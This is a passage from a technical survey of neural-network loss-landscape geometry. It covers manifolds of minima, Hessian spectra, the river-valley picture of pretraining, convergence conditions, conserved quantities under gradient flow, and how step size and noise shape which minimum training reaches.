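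The theorem allows the manifold to be empty. Cooper rules this out for networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units, with an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increases smoothly for positive ones. She projects the examples onto a line, numbers them in order, and sets the bias of unit j so that it is active only for example j and later ones. She can then choose the output weights one at a time, because each new unit fits one more example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. Much narrower networks can probably fit their data too, but this argument does not cover them.

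The theorem also does not imply that the manifold is connected, since the hyperbola has two branches. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a connected manifold of global minima in networks wider than the smallest one that fits the target function. It also mentions a two-layer ReLU network with isolated global minima, so the smoothness assumption matters.

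The Hessian of the squared loss is

H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

At a perfect fit every rᵢ is zero, so H = JᵀJ. Where J has rank n, H has n positive eigenvalues, and its other d − n eigenvalues are zero, one for each direction along the manifold. The positive eigenvalues are also the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix JJᵀ. On the hyperbola, JJᵀ is the number x² + y², which is the sharpness.

### Measured curvature

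Between 2016 and 2020, Levent Sagun, Vardan Papyan, Behrooz Ghorbani and others measured the Hessians of trained networks. They found a few directions of high curvature and many more flat ones, according to *AMUSE* (2026). In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues found that the sorted Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a simple power law.

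Counting parameters explains why the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, but not why so few of the others are large. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, attributes this pattern to symmetry. For example, a k × k matrix of ones is unchanged when its coordinates are permuted, and its eigenvalues are k (once) and 0 (k − 1 times). A small change to the entries spreads the zeros into a narrow cluster and leaves one large outlier. Arjevani argues that a trained network's Hessian is similarly close to a highly symmetric one, and applies the idea to convolutional networks and transformers.

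For a small transformer, one can compute every eigenvalue. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) does this for a simplified GPT model trained to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue is about 217, and most are near zero.

For a model with a billion parameters the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. However, one can approximate its product with any vector v from two gradients:

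Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)]/(2ε).

The Lanczos algorithm estimates the distribution of eigenvalues from a series of such products. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied it to open language models. For Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, isolated large eigenvalues appeared when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², numerical errors hid them, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much text hardly changed the result.

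Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found large negative eigenvalues. The model was therefore not at a minimum of the loss on the test text, and they infer that it had not memorized that text. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

Many researchers save computation by setting the second derivatives between parameters in different layers to zero. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation to obtain a power-law tail for Llama 2-7B. Granziol and Juarev tested the approximation on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and found that the error in the Hessian–vector product was on average 94 per cent as large as the correct product. A spectrum computed layer by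 layer may therefore look quite different from that of the full Hessian.

The spectrum also changes during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. The largest eigenvalues rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply. This helps explain warmup, the practice of starting with a small step size and raising it gradually. Over an eightfold range of peak step sizes, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak.

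### The river valley

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A common schedule, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the step size high for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the stable phase, then drops sharply during the decay. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this happens because the loss surface resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The river is a curve that slopes downhill, unlike a manifold of minima. On it, the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian, and the loss rises steeply in all other directions.

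A simple example is L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y, where the river is the line x = 0. Each step of gradient descent moves y by η, whatever the curvature γ. Now add noise of standard deviation σ to the x-component of the gradient. The noise keeps x from settling, and after many steps it raises the average loss by

ησ²/(2(2 − ηγ)).

Larger steps therefore move faster along the river but hold the iterates higher on the valley walls. With γ = 10, σ = 10 and a start at the origin, the average losses are:

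| Step size | Loss after 40 steps | Loss after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| 0.1 throughout | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 for 40 steps, then 0.01 | 1.00 | −3.87 |

After 40 steps, the run with large steps has travelled ten times as far along the river as the run with small steps, but its loss is higher. Reducing the step size then lets the iterates sink to the river, and the loss falls to reflect the distance travelled.

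Wen and colleagues proved that gradient flow approaches a slowly curving river and follows it, and that gradient descent started on the river stays close to it. For gradient descent with noise, they assumed a straight river and found that the loss splits in the same way, into a part that decreases as training moves along the river and a part proportional to the step size η. The theorem for noiseless descent requires η < γ/(2γ_max²), where γ and γ_max are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the walls. If these bounds are 1 and 200, η must be below 0.0000125, although the stability limit is 0.01.

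To look for the valley in a real model, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant step size and evaluated the loss along the straight line between its parameters after 20 billion tokens and after 25 billion. The loss dipped between the two ends of the line, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley. In a second run, they lowered the step size from 20 billion tokens onward, and the loss fell steadily along the line from the earlier parameters to the later ones.

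Minhak Song and colleagues tested the roles of the two kinds of direction more directly. They restricted each update to the few steepest directions of the Hessian, and the loss hardly fell. Updates restricted to the remaining, flatter directions still reduced the loss effectively.

Zhou and colleagues tested how the noise depends on the batch size B. Averaging over B examples divides the noise variance by B, so the height on the walls should depend on η/B. The validation loss followed nearly the same curve whether they divided η by 16, multiplied B by 16, or divided η by four and multiplied B by four. The curve was clearly different when they only divided η by four.

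These experiments support a separation between steep directions, where noise dominates, and flat ones, where most of the progress occurs. The evidence for a single river is weaker, because a dip in the loss between two noisy iterates would also appear in an ordinary bowl, and a power-law spectrum has no obvious gap between steep and flat directions. Wen and colleagues suggest replacing the curve with a river of several dimensions but leave the analysis to future work. *Through the River* (2025) calls the picture a hypothesis and lists similar proposals from other groups, which describe ravines, basins or ill-conditioned valleys. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the picture to momentum, which speeds up travel along the river by permitting larger steps.

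Wen and colleagues propose that text produces such a surface because predictable tokens create the flat directions and ambiguous tokens the steep ones. They studied a toy language in which a city's name is followed by the name of a resident, with a separate set of parameters for each city. At the minimum, the Hessian eigenvalues of a city's loss add up to 1 − Σⱼpⱼ², where pⱼ is the probability of name j. This sum is 0.5 for a city with two equally likely names and about 0.02 for a city where one of the two has probability 0.99. Training with large steps can keep increasing the model's confidence about the predictable city, but it needs small steps to settle on the right probabilities for the ambiguous one.

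### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

On a sloping river the loss falls, but perhaps not to its minimum. To prove that it does, one can require the gradient to be large wherever the loss is high. Suppose that the minimum loss is 0. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition states that for some constant α > 0

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ αL(θ).

This is Łojasiewicz's inequality with exponent 1/2, but it must hold throughout the region that training visits, not only near a critical point. Every critical point in the region is then a global minimum. Under gradient flow,

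dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2αL,  and so  L(t) ≤ e^(−2αt)L(0).

When gradient descent uses η = 1/K, the condition and the descent lemma together imply that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − α/K. The loss need not be convex, and the minima may form a manifold.

Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, explain how the condition arises in networks. For the squared loss the gradient is Jᵀr, so

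‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ_min‖r‖² = 2λ_min L,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. The condition holds with α = λ_min as long as this eigenvalue stays above some positive number. That requires J to have rank n, the same requirement that makes the minima a smooth manifold. Under the flow the errors obey dr/dt = −JJᵀr. If JJᵀ is constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors decays at its own rate λ, and the smallest eigenvalue determines how long the last errors persist.

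Near a perfect fit, the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is the sharpness and limits the step size. If the eigenvalues of JJᵀ range from 0.01 to 200, gradient descent with a step size of 1/200 removes the error along the steepest direction in one step, but needs about 20,000 steps to reduce the error along the flattest direction by a factor of e.

For (1 − xy)²/2, JJᵀ = x² + y² vanishes at the origin, so no α works everywhere. But the flow conserves x² − y², and x² + y² is never smaller than |x² − y²|. From (2, 0), the condition therefore holds with α = 4 along the whole path, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−8t). From x = y = ε, the conserved quantity is zero, so this bound doesn't guarantee a rate, which fits the long plateau near the saddle. Min and colleagues describe a generalization to two-layer linear networks, where the loss decays exponentially if a matrix that measures the imbalance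 between the layers has high enough rank at the start.

### Two limits of infinite width

In nonlinear networks it is hard to keep λ_min away from zero, because J changes during training. One solution is to make the network so wide that J barely changes. A network with m hidden units, one input and linear activations shows how this works. Let its output be

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ,

with loss (1 − f)²/2. Here JJᵀ is the number κ = (1/m)Σᵢ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²), and gradient flow gives

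df/dt = κ(1 − f),  dκ/dt = 4f(1 − f)/m.

Therefore, κ² − 4f²/m is conserved. If f starts at 0 and κ at 2, then by the time f reaches 1, κ has grown to √(4 + 4/m), which is 2.83 for one unit but only 2.001 for 1,000 units. Each unit in the wide network has to move only a little to change the output, so the network behaves almost like its linear approximation at the starting point.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues called the corresponding function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel. They showed that as the width goes to infinity, this kernel tends to a fixed kernel and stays constant during training. Simon Du and colleagues later proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of deep residual networks to zero at finite width. According to *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), results of this kind require a width at least polynomial in the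 number of training examples. Min and colleagues add that the required width is often exponential in the depth.

Chaoyue Liu, Libin Zhu and Mikhail Belkin connected these results to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Wang (2026) writes in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that they showed networks with enough parameters satisfy the condition outside certain singular regions. Wang objects that training may enter regions where the condition does not hold with any single constant α.

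In the kernel limit, training with squared loss amounts to regression on fixed features, which the random starting weights determine. Errors along the kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues vanish first, so some functions are much easier to learn than others. But the hidden units hardly adapt to the data, and Min and colleagues report that networks trained this way generalize poorly in practice. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) qualifies the usual claim that the kernel limit learns no features, noting that regression with the kernel can still fit complex functions.

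The other limit divides the sum over units by m instead of √m. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets individual units move substantially. In the example, f becomes (1/m)Σᵢxᵢyᵢ, and the step size is multiplied by m to compensate for the smaller gradients. The conserved quantity is now κ² − 4f², so κ grows from 2 to 2.83 at every width.

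In the mean-field limit, where m tends to infinity, one can describe the network by the distribution of its units' parameters instead of listing them. Training then moves this distribution. The network's output is an average over the distribution, so a loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the distribution, although it is not convex in the parameters of the individual units.

In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach used this limit to study networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, under conditions on the activation and with a starting distribution spread over enough directions, if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Roughly, if some kind of unit could still reduce the loss, a few such units are already present and will grow. Units can learn features in this limit, but the theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a finite width that is sufficient.

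### Bad local minima and unfitted data

Finite networks can have bad local minima. The simplest case is one ReLU unit with loss (1 − a·max(0, w))²/2. Wherever w is negative, the output is 0, the loss is 1/2 and the gradient is zero. If the initial w is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, gradient descent therefore never moves from its starting point half the time. If the network sums m such units, initialized independently, the chance that all of them start inactive is 2^(−m), or about one in a thousand for ten units.

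Width reduces this particular risk, but training can still get stuck in less trivial ways. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) reviews evidence on small two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. Nearly all target networks seem to produce bad local minima, and training is highly likely to end in one. The review concludes that arbitrarily bad examples exist at any finite size, but that the loss surface becomes simpler as networks grow.

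For large language models, the main difficulty is instead that they cannot fit all their targets. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Every token is a target, so there are about 570 targets per parameter. The formula d − n would give a negative dimension. The matrix JJᵀ has at least n rows but a rank of at most d, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the proof of exponential decay fails.

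Text contains identical passages with different continuations, and no model can assign probability 1 to every continuation. Language-model pretraining also typically uses most of its text only about once, so the model has little opportunity to memorize it. The theorems that guarantee zero training loss therefore do not explain why pretraining works.

The loss still has flat directions. In a transformer's attention layer, for example, the scores that determine which tokens influence one another usually depend only on the product of two matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse leaves the scores unchanged, which gives 4,096 flat directions for an attention head of size 64. Any minima of the pretraining loss therefore still form continuous families, though not for the reason Cooper gave.

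### Finite networks and transformers

When the minimum loss L* is above zero, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can be stated with L − L* in place of L. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves this condition for a one-layer transformer that learns to imitate a step of gradient descent but cannot do so perfectly. The parameters converge exponentially fast to a minimum. Not every transformer converges this fast. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that learns from a teacher model, and proves that the excess loss after T steps is proportional to 1/T. The loss falls at the same rate under gradient flow on e^(−x).

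For deeper transformers, the convergence guarantees depend on a favourable initialization. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves exponential convergence to a global minimum under conditions on the initial weights and the step size. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) obtains global exponential convergence in the mean-field limit for a single attention layer, but only local convergence for deep models.

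Barboni and colleagues let both the depth and the number of attention heads tend to infinity, and show that gradient flow reaches a global minimum if the tangent kernel is positive at the start and the initial loss is small enough. Their condition for a positive kernel concerns only the training inputs, each of which is a distribution μ of tokens. The functions ln ∫e^(x·y) dμ(y), one for each input, must be linearly independent even after one adds linear and constant terms. Randomly drawn token sequences almost surely satisfy this. Assuming a small initial loss is harder to justify, because it means training begins close to a solution.

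Finite networks that start far from a solution are the hardest case. In May 2026, *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* said that a general theory for them, without kernel scaling or special structure, was still elusive. Wang's result, published in June 2026, comes closest to such a theory. It covers many architectures with smooth activations, including multi-layer transformers that meet a width condition. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the neighbourhood of a critical point. The permitted step size depends on the network's depth and its narrowest parts, but not on its largest width. Wang also proves that every critical point outside a certain set of measure zero is a global minimum.

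These two statements together do not prove that training finds a global minimum, because critical points can themselves form a set of measure zero. For (1 − xy)²/2, every critical point except the origin is a global minimum. The origin has measure zero, but some trajectories still converge to it. Ruling out such limits requires a further argument, which the saddle theorem provides if the point is a strict saddle. But deep networks also have saddles without negative curvature.

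## Which of many equally good minima does training reach?

All the points on a manifold of minima have the same loss. Which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the step size and the noise in the gradient. The two-parameter network with loss (1 − xy)²/2 is simple enough that we can calculate all three effects.

### What gradient flow conserves

Write r = 1 − xy for the error. Under gradient flow dx/dt = ry and dy/dt = rx, so

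d(x²)/dt = 2rxy = d(y²)/dt.

Since x² and y² change at the same rate, their difference C = x² − y² stays constant. A path that reaches a minimum therefore follows the curve x² − y² = C until it meets the hyperbola xy = 1. Because (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4(xy)², the sharpness x² + y² at that minimum is

√(C² + 4).

From the start (2, 0.1), C is 3.99, and the flow ends at about (2.056, 0.486), where the sharpness is 4.46. The flattest minima have sharpness 2, but the flow reaches them only from starts with x = y, because it preserves any initial imbalance between the two parameters.

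The conserved quantity comes from a symmetry: multiplying x by a positive number and dividing y by the same number does not change the loss. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, explain the connection in general. Let v(θ) be the direction in which a symmetry moves the parameters, which is (x, −y) in this example. The loss is constant in that direction, so ∇L · v = 0. If v is the gradient of some function Q, then along the flow

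dQ/dt = v · dθ/dt = −v · ∇L = 0.

For v = (x, −y), Q is (x² − y²)/2. Kunin and colleagues describe three symmetries that are common in networks.

| Change that leaves the loss the same | Where it occurs | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one number to a group of weights | The weights from one unit into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Sum of the weights |
| Multiplying a group of weights by one number | Weights before batch normalization, which standardizes a unit's input over each minibatch | Sum of their squares |
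| Multiplying one group and dividing another | Incoming and outgoing weights of a linear or ReLU unit | Difference between the two sums of squares |

Linear layers have more symmetries than ReLU layers. If a network multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, one can replace these matrices by AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible A. As *Keep the Momentum* (2024) explains, such invariances lead directly to conserved quantities. Here they give the whole matrix

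W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

which is the matrix Josz used to show that the flow stays bounded. A ReLU layer allows only a separate positive rescaling of each hidden unit, so only the diagonal entries of this matrix are conserved.

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) looked for other conserved quantities, meaning functions of the parameters that stay constant under the flow for every training set. The gradient of such a function must be perpendicular to every direction in which some training set can push the parameters. It must also be perpendicular to the new directions that arise from alternating small pushes, which are computed with Lie brackets. The number of independent conserved quantities is the number of parameters minus the number of these directions that are independent. In the two-parameter network, every training set pushes along (y, x), so there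 is 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity.

Except at degenerate parameter values, Marcotte and her coauthors found no conserved quantities beyond the known ones in two-layer networks. With m hidden units, a ReLU network has m of them, and a linear network has m(m + 1)/2 if m is at most the number of inputs and outputs combined. With 784 inputs, 50 hidden units, ten outputs and no biases, each network has 39,700 parameters; the ReLU network has 50 conserved quantities and the linear one has 1,275. In the two-parameter network, the conserved quantity and the branch of the hyperbola that the path reaches determine the endpoint. In larger networks, the conserved quantities only partly constrain the endpoint, which also depends on the data and the rest of the starting point.

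*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the count to the layers of modern networks. A convolutional ReLU block has one conserved quantity per hidden channel. In an attention layer, gradient flow conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ for the query and key matrices Q and K, and VVᵀ − OOᵀ for the value and output matrices V and O. These are the only conserved quantities when there is a single attention head. With several heads, each head has its own pair, but nobody has proved that there are no others. Adding a skip connection around a block does not change its conserved quantities. The analysis of transformers leaves out their normalization layers.

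These conservation laws hold for plain gradient flow. Marcotte and her coauthors also examined a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each derivative. In their computations for two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conserved quantities except in the one-by-one case, where |x| − |y| is constant.

### What finite steps change

Gradient descent replaces x by x + ηry and y by y + ηrx. Squaring and subtracting gives

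x² − y² → (1 − η²r²)(x² − y²).

The terms in η cancel, as they do for the flow, but a term in η² remains. The imbalance shrinks whenever η|r| is between 0 and √2. At a minimum, r is zero, so the imbalance stops shrinking.

With η = 0.5, the stability limit on sharpness is 4, so gradient descent from (2, 0.1) cannot converge to the minimum that the flow reaches, where the sharpness is 4.46. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the minimum that the flow would reach from each iterate.

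| Step | x | y | Loss | x² − y² | Sharpness at the flow's endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.320 | 3.990 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 2.040 | 0.900 | 0.349 | 3.352 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.664 | 0.047 | 0.424 | 2.766 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 1.686 | 0.814 | 0.069 | 2.179 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.534 | 0.501 | 0.027 | 2.104 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 1.592 | 0.679 | 0.003 | 2.075 | 2.88 |
| Limit | 1.573 | 0.636 | 0 | 2.071 | 2.88 |

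Every step overshoots the hyperbola, and the loss rises twice before it falls. These large errors remove almost half of the imbalance in three steps. After one step, gradient flow from the current point would already end at a stable minimum, with sharpness 3.90, but the error is still large, so further steps keep reducing the imbalance. Training therefore ends at a minimum with sharpness well below the stability limit.

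Small steps shrink the imbalance far less. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²r², and along a path close to the flow the product of these factors is about exp(−η∫r² dt). Hofmann evaluates the integral in closed form. Starting from (2, 0.1), the integral is 0.078, so the imbalance falls by only 0.08 per cent at η = 0.01, compared with 48 per cent at η = 0.5.

### Proofs of balancing

The identity shows that the imbalance shrinks but not that training converges. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved convergence when x and y are vectors and the loss is (1 − x·y)²/2. From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if

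η ≤ min{4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4), 1/3}.

Near a very unbalanced minimum, the sharpness S is close to ‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖², so the theorem allows step sizes of almost 4/S, twice the local stability limit. In the first phase of the proof, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² falls, either at every step or at every other step. In the second, the iterates converge to one of the flatter minima.

At the limit point, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² is at most 2/η. This is the stability limit, which the theorem of Ahn and colleagues already implies for almost every convergent run, so the new result is convergence itself. Balancing can be much stronger than the bound implies. In one run with ten-dimensional vectors, ‖x₀‖ = 18, ‖y₀‖ = 0.09 and η ≈ 0.0122, ‖x − y‖ fell from 18.0 to 0.015, while the bound guarantees only a value below about 12.7. The convergence theorem does not cover the trajectory in the table, because η = 0.5 exceeds 1/3.

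Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, studied the sharpness at the flow's endpoint, shown in the last column of the table. For linear networks of any depth with one unit per layer, they described a set of parameters that gradient descent never leaves once inside. Within this set, that sharpness never increases. The start (2, 0.1) lies outside the set for η = 0.5, but the next iterate lies inside.

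According to a second theorem, training ends with sharpness close to the stability limit 2/η if the loss is already very small when the sharpness at the flow's endpoint drops below 2/η. The loss then decays exponentially, too fast for the imbalance to shrink much further. In the table, the loss was still 0.349 when this sharpness dropped below 2/η, so the final sharpness is 2.88 instead of nearly 4.

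Hofmann calculated that if training starts beside a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the limit, it ends at a minimum whose sharpness is, to leading order, the same distance below the limit. The error grows and alternates in sign, each swing reduces the imbalance, and the swings die out once the nearby minima are stable. At η = 0.5, where the limit is 4, training that starts beside a minimum of sharpness 4.1 ends at one of sharpness about 3.9.

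Balance can also apply across parallel pathways in a network. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses several linear pathways whose outputs are added together, and proves that equal contributions from the pathways give the lowest sharpness among nearby solutions. For example, if two three-layer pathways must produce a total of 1, the sharpness is 2.38 when each contributes half and 3 when one contributes the whole amount.

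### Imbalance in real networks

For any two groups of weights with the rescaling symmetry, one step of gradient descent changes the difference between their sums of squares by exactly

η²(‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two groups. In the two-parameter network the larger parameter always has the smaller gradient, so the difference shrinks. Kunin and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this in general. Even a slightly larger model can behave differently. When Hofmann made x a vector, with several targets and a shared number y, the exact formula for ‖x‖² − y² gained an extra term that is never negative and can increase the imbalance.

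Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet with η = 0.1 and minibatches of 256. Over 100 epochs, the predicted curves for the formerly conserved quantities matched the measured ones almost perfectly. The predictions used the gradient norms recorded during training, so they confirm the mechanism but do not forecast the endpoint. The difference between two neighbouring convolutional layers decayed exponentially when weight decay was strong and otherwise followed no simple pattern.

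Marcotte and her coauthors measured the drift in ResNet-18 over 50 minibatch steps with η between 0.001 and 0.005 and found it proportional to η², consistent with their theoretical bound. They found the same scaling for the query and key matrices of a transformer trained on film reviews. Over a fixed flow time, rather than a fixed number of steps, the drift scales with η, because the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η.

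Kreisler and colleagues computed the sharpness at the flow's endpoint during full-batch training of three image classifiers. The sharpness fell to about 2/η in each, apart from an occasional slight rise early in training. Repeatedly following the flow to convergence takes so much computation that they used only 100 or 1,000 training images.

Such effects may also change a network's predictions. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 scales. With minibatches of 128 and an initial step size of 0.001, training accuracy reached at least 99.5 per cent at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this range almost unchanged. The range shrank to about 8 percentage points at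 a step size of 0.1 and to about 4 with Adam. A standard recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated it and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy.

So a network that fits its training data can still depend strongly on its starting point. The cause is less certain, because these networks use batch normalization. Multiplying normalized weights by c leaves the function unchanged but divides their gradient by c, so each step changes the weights c² times less relative to their size. Runs with large initial weights therefore also had a smaller effective step size, which may explain part of their poor accuracy.

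### Noise moves the parameters along the minima

Full-batch gradient descent stops once it reaches a minimum. Random errors in the labels keep it moving. Suppose that at each step the desired output of the two-parameter network is 1 + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ². The error is then r + ξ, and each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(r + ξ)². Near the hyperbola r is small, so on average the factor is about 1 − η²σ², and after k steps the imbalance has shrunk by about

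exp(−η²σ²k).

With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a network that starts at (2, 0.1) gets close to the hyperbola within a few dozen to a hundred steps, but the imbalance takes about a million steps to fall by a factor of e. Over several million steps the sharpness drops from 4.46 to nearly 2, while the loss measured against the true label stays close to zero.

The same drift occurs in any valley whose curvature varies along its floor. Let s be the position along the floor, λ(s) the curvature across it and δ the displacement from it. The loss is λ(s)δ²/2, and its slope along the valley is λ′(s)δ²/2, so gradient descent moves the parameters toward lower curvature whenever δ is not zero. Label noise keeps the average of δ² near ησ²/2. Each step therefore moves the parameters along the floor by about η²σ²λ′(s)/4 on average, and the number of steps needed for a noticeable move is proportional to 1/η².

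In 2020 Guy Blanc and colleagues proved that networks trained with squared loss and label noise drift in this way. The drift reduces the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. At a perfect fit, this average is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Their analysis covers about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the parameters to travel far. In 2021 Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora extended the theory to the full timescale of 1/η² steps and showed that, in the limit of small η, the parameters follow a gradient flow of the trace within the manifold of minima.

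If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the parameters wander randomly along the manifold as well as drifting, and the drift lowers the product of the nonzero eigenvalues instead of their sum. Under squared loss, ordinary minibatch noise disappears at a perfect fit, so the drift stops. The drift can continue if the labels are noisy, if random data augmentation keeps changing the inputs, or if the network cannot fit all its data.

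Das and colleagues found signs of the 1/η² timescale in their networks. For minibatches of size b, the theory suggests measuring training by the sum of η²/b over all steps. When plotted against this sum, the curves showing how much accuracy depended on the initial scale roughly coincided for five batch sizes. The sum also explains why longer training did not help. At η = 0.001 and b = 128, it was only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At η = 0.01 and b = 16, it reached 4.7, and accuracy depended much less on the initial scale. Das and colleagues present these timescales as a guide rather than a proven result for such networks.

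Drift along the hyperbola does not change predictions, but in larger models drift can. Consider a linear model whose weight on input i is the product wᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, and suppose each input has mean square 1. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²). For given wᵢ, this sum is smallest when |xᵢ| = |yᵢ|, where it equals 2Σ|wᵢ|. Reducing the trace therefore favours fits with a small sum of absolute weights, which tend to have many weights equal to zero.

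Li, Wang and Arora proved a result of this kind for a closely related model. If only κ of the d true weights are nonzero, training with label noise recovers them from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Without the noise, gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to d.

### Do flatter minima generalize better?

In that model, the drift helps because the true weights are sparse. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima are better in general. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its parameters need less precision, and that networks with simpler descriptions generalize better. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy. In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware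 minimization, an optimizer that looks for parameters whose neighbors also have low loss. It improved test accuracy on many image benchmarks.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that scaling up one layer of a ReLU network and scaling down the next to compensate changes the sharpness without changing the network's predictions, just as moving along the hyperbola does in the two-parameter network. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalizes.

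Defenders of flatness can reply that measuring it relative to the size of the weights removes the effect of rescaling. They can also argue that training does not produce arbitrarily rescaled networks, because the usual initial weights are fairly balanced, and large steps and weight decay often reduce the remaining imbalance. If so, comparing the flatness of networks trained in similar ways could still be informative. Yiding Jiang and colleagues supported this view in 2019, when they compared more than 40 measures on thousands of small image classifiers and found some sharpness measures among the best predictors of generalization.

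In 2023, however, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling did not correlate well with test performance in larger image classifiers and fine-tuned language models. The measures mainly reflected training settings such as the step size, and these settings improved test performance in some cases and hurt it in others. Sharper networks often did better on data unlike the training set.

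In 2023, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma found that whether the flattest minima of two-layer ReLU networks generalize depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases every flattest minimum generalizes, while in others some generalize badly, and sharpness-aware training avoids the bad ones only in some of these cases. Flatness alone therefore does not reliably explain why large steps or noise improve test accuracy.

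## What happens in small models when the step size passes the stability limit?

Above the stability limit, gradient descent on a parabola diverges. On a loss whose curvature varies, the iterates can instead settle into a cycle around a minimum or move chaotically within a bounded region.

### One loss at every step size

The two-valley loss L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 shows all of these behaviours. Its gradient descent map is

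G(x) = (1 + η)x − ηx³,

which also governs the two-parameter network with loss (1 − xy)²/2 whenever x = y. Hofmann works out where the behaviour changes:

| Step size η | Typical long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| below 0.828 | Converges to a minimum, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Converges to a minimum, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points around a minimum |
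| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles of period 4, then 8, 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Chaos within one valley, interrupted by ranges with stable cycles |
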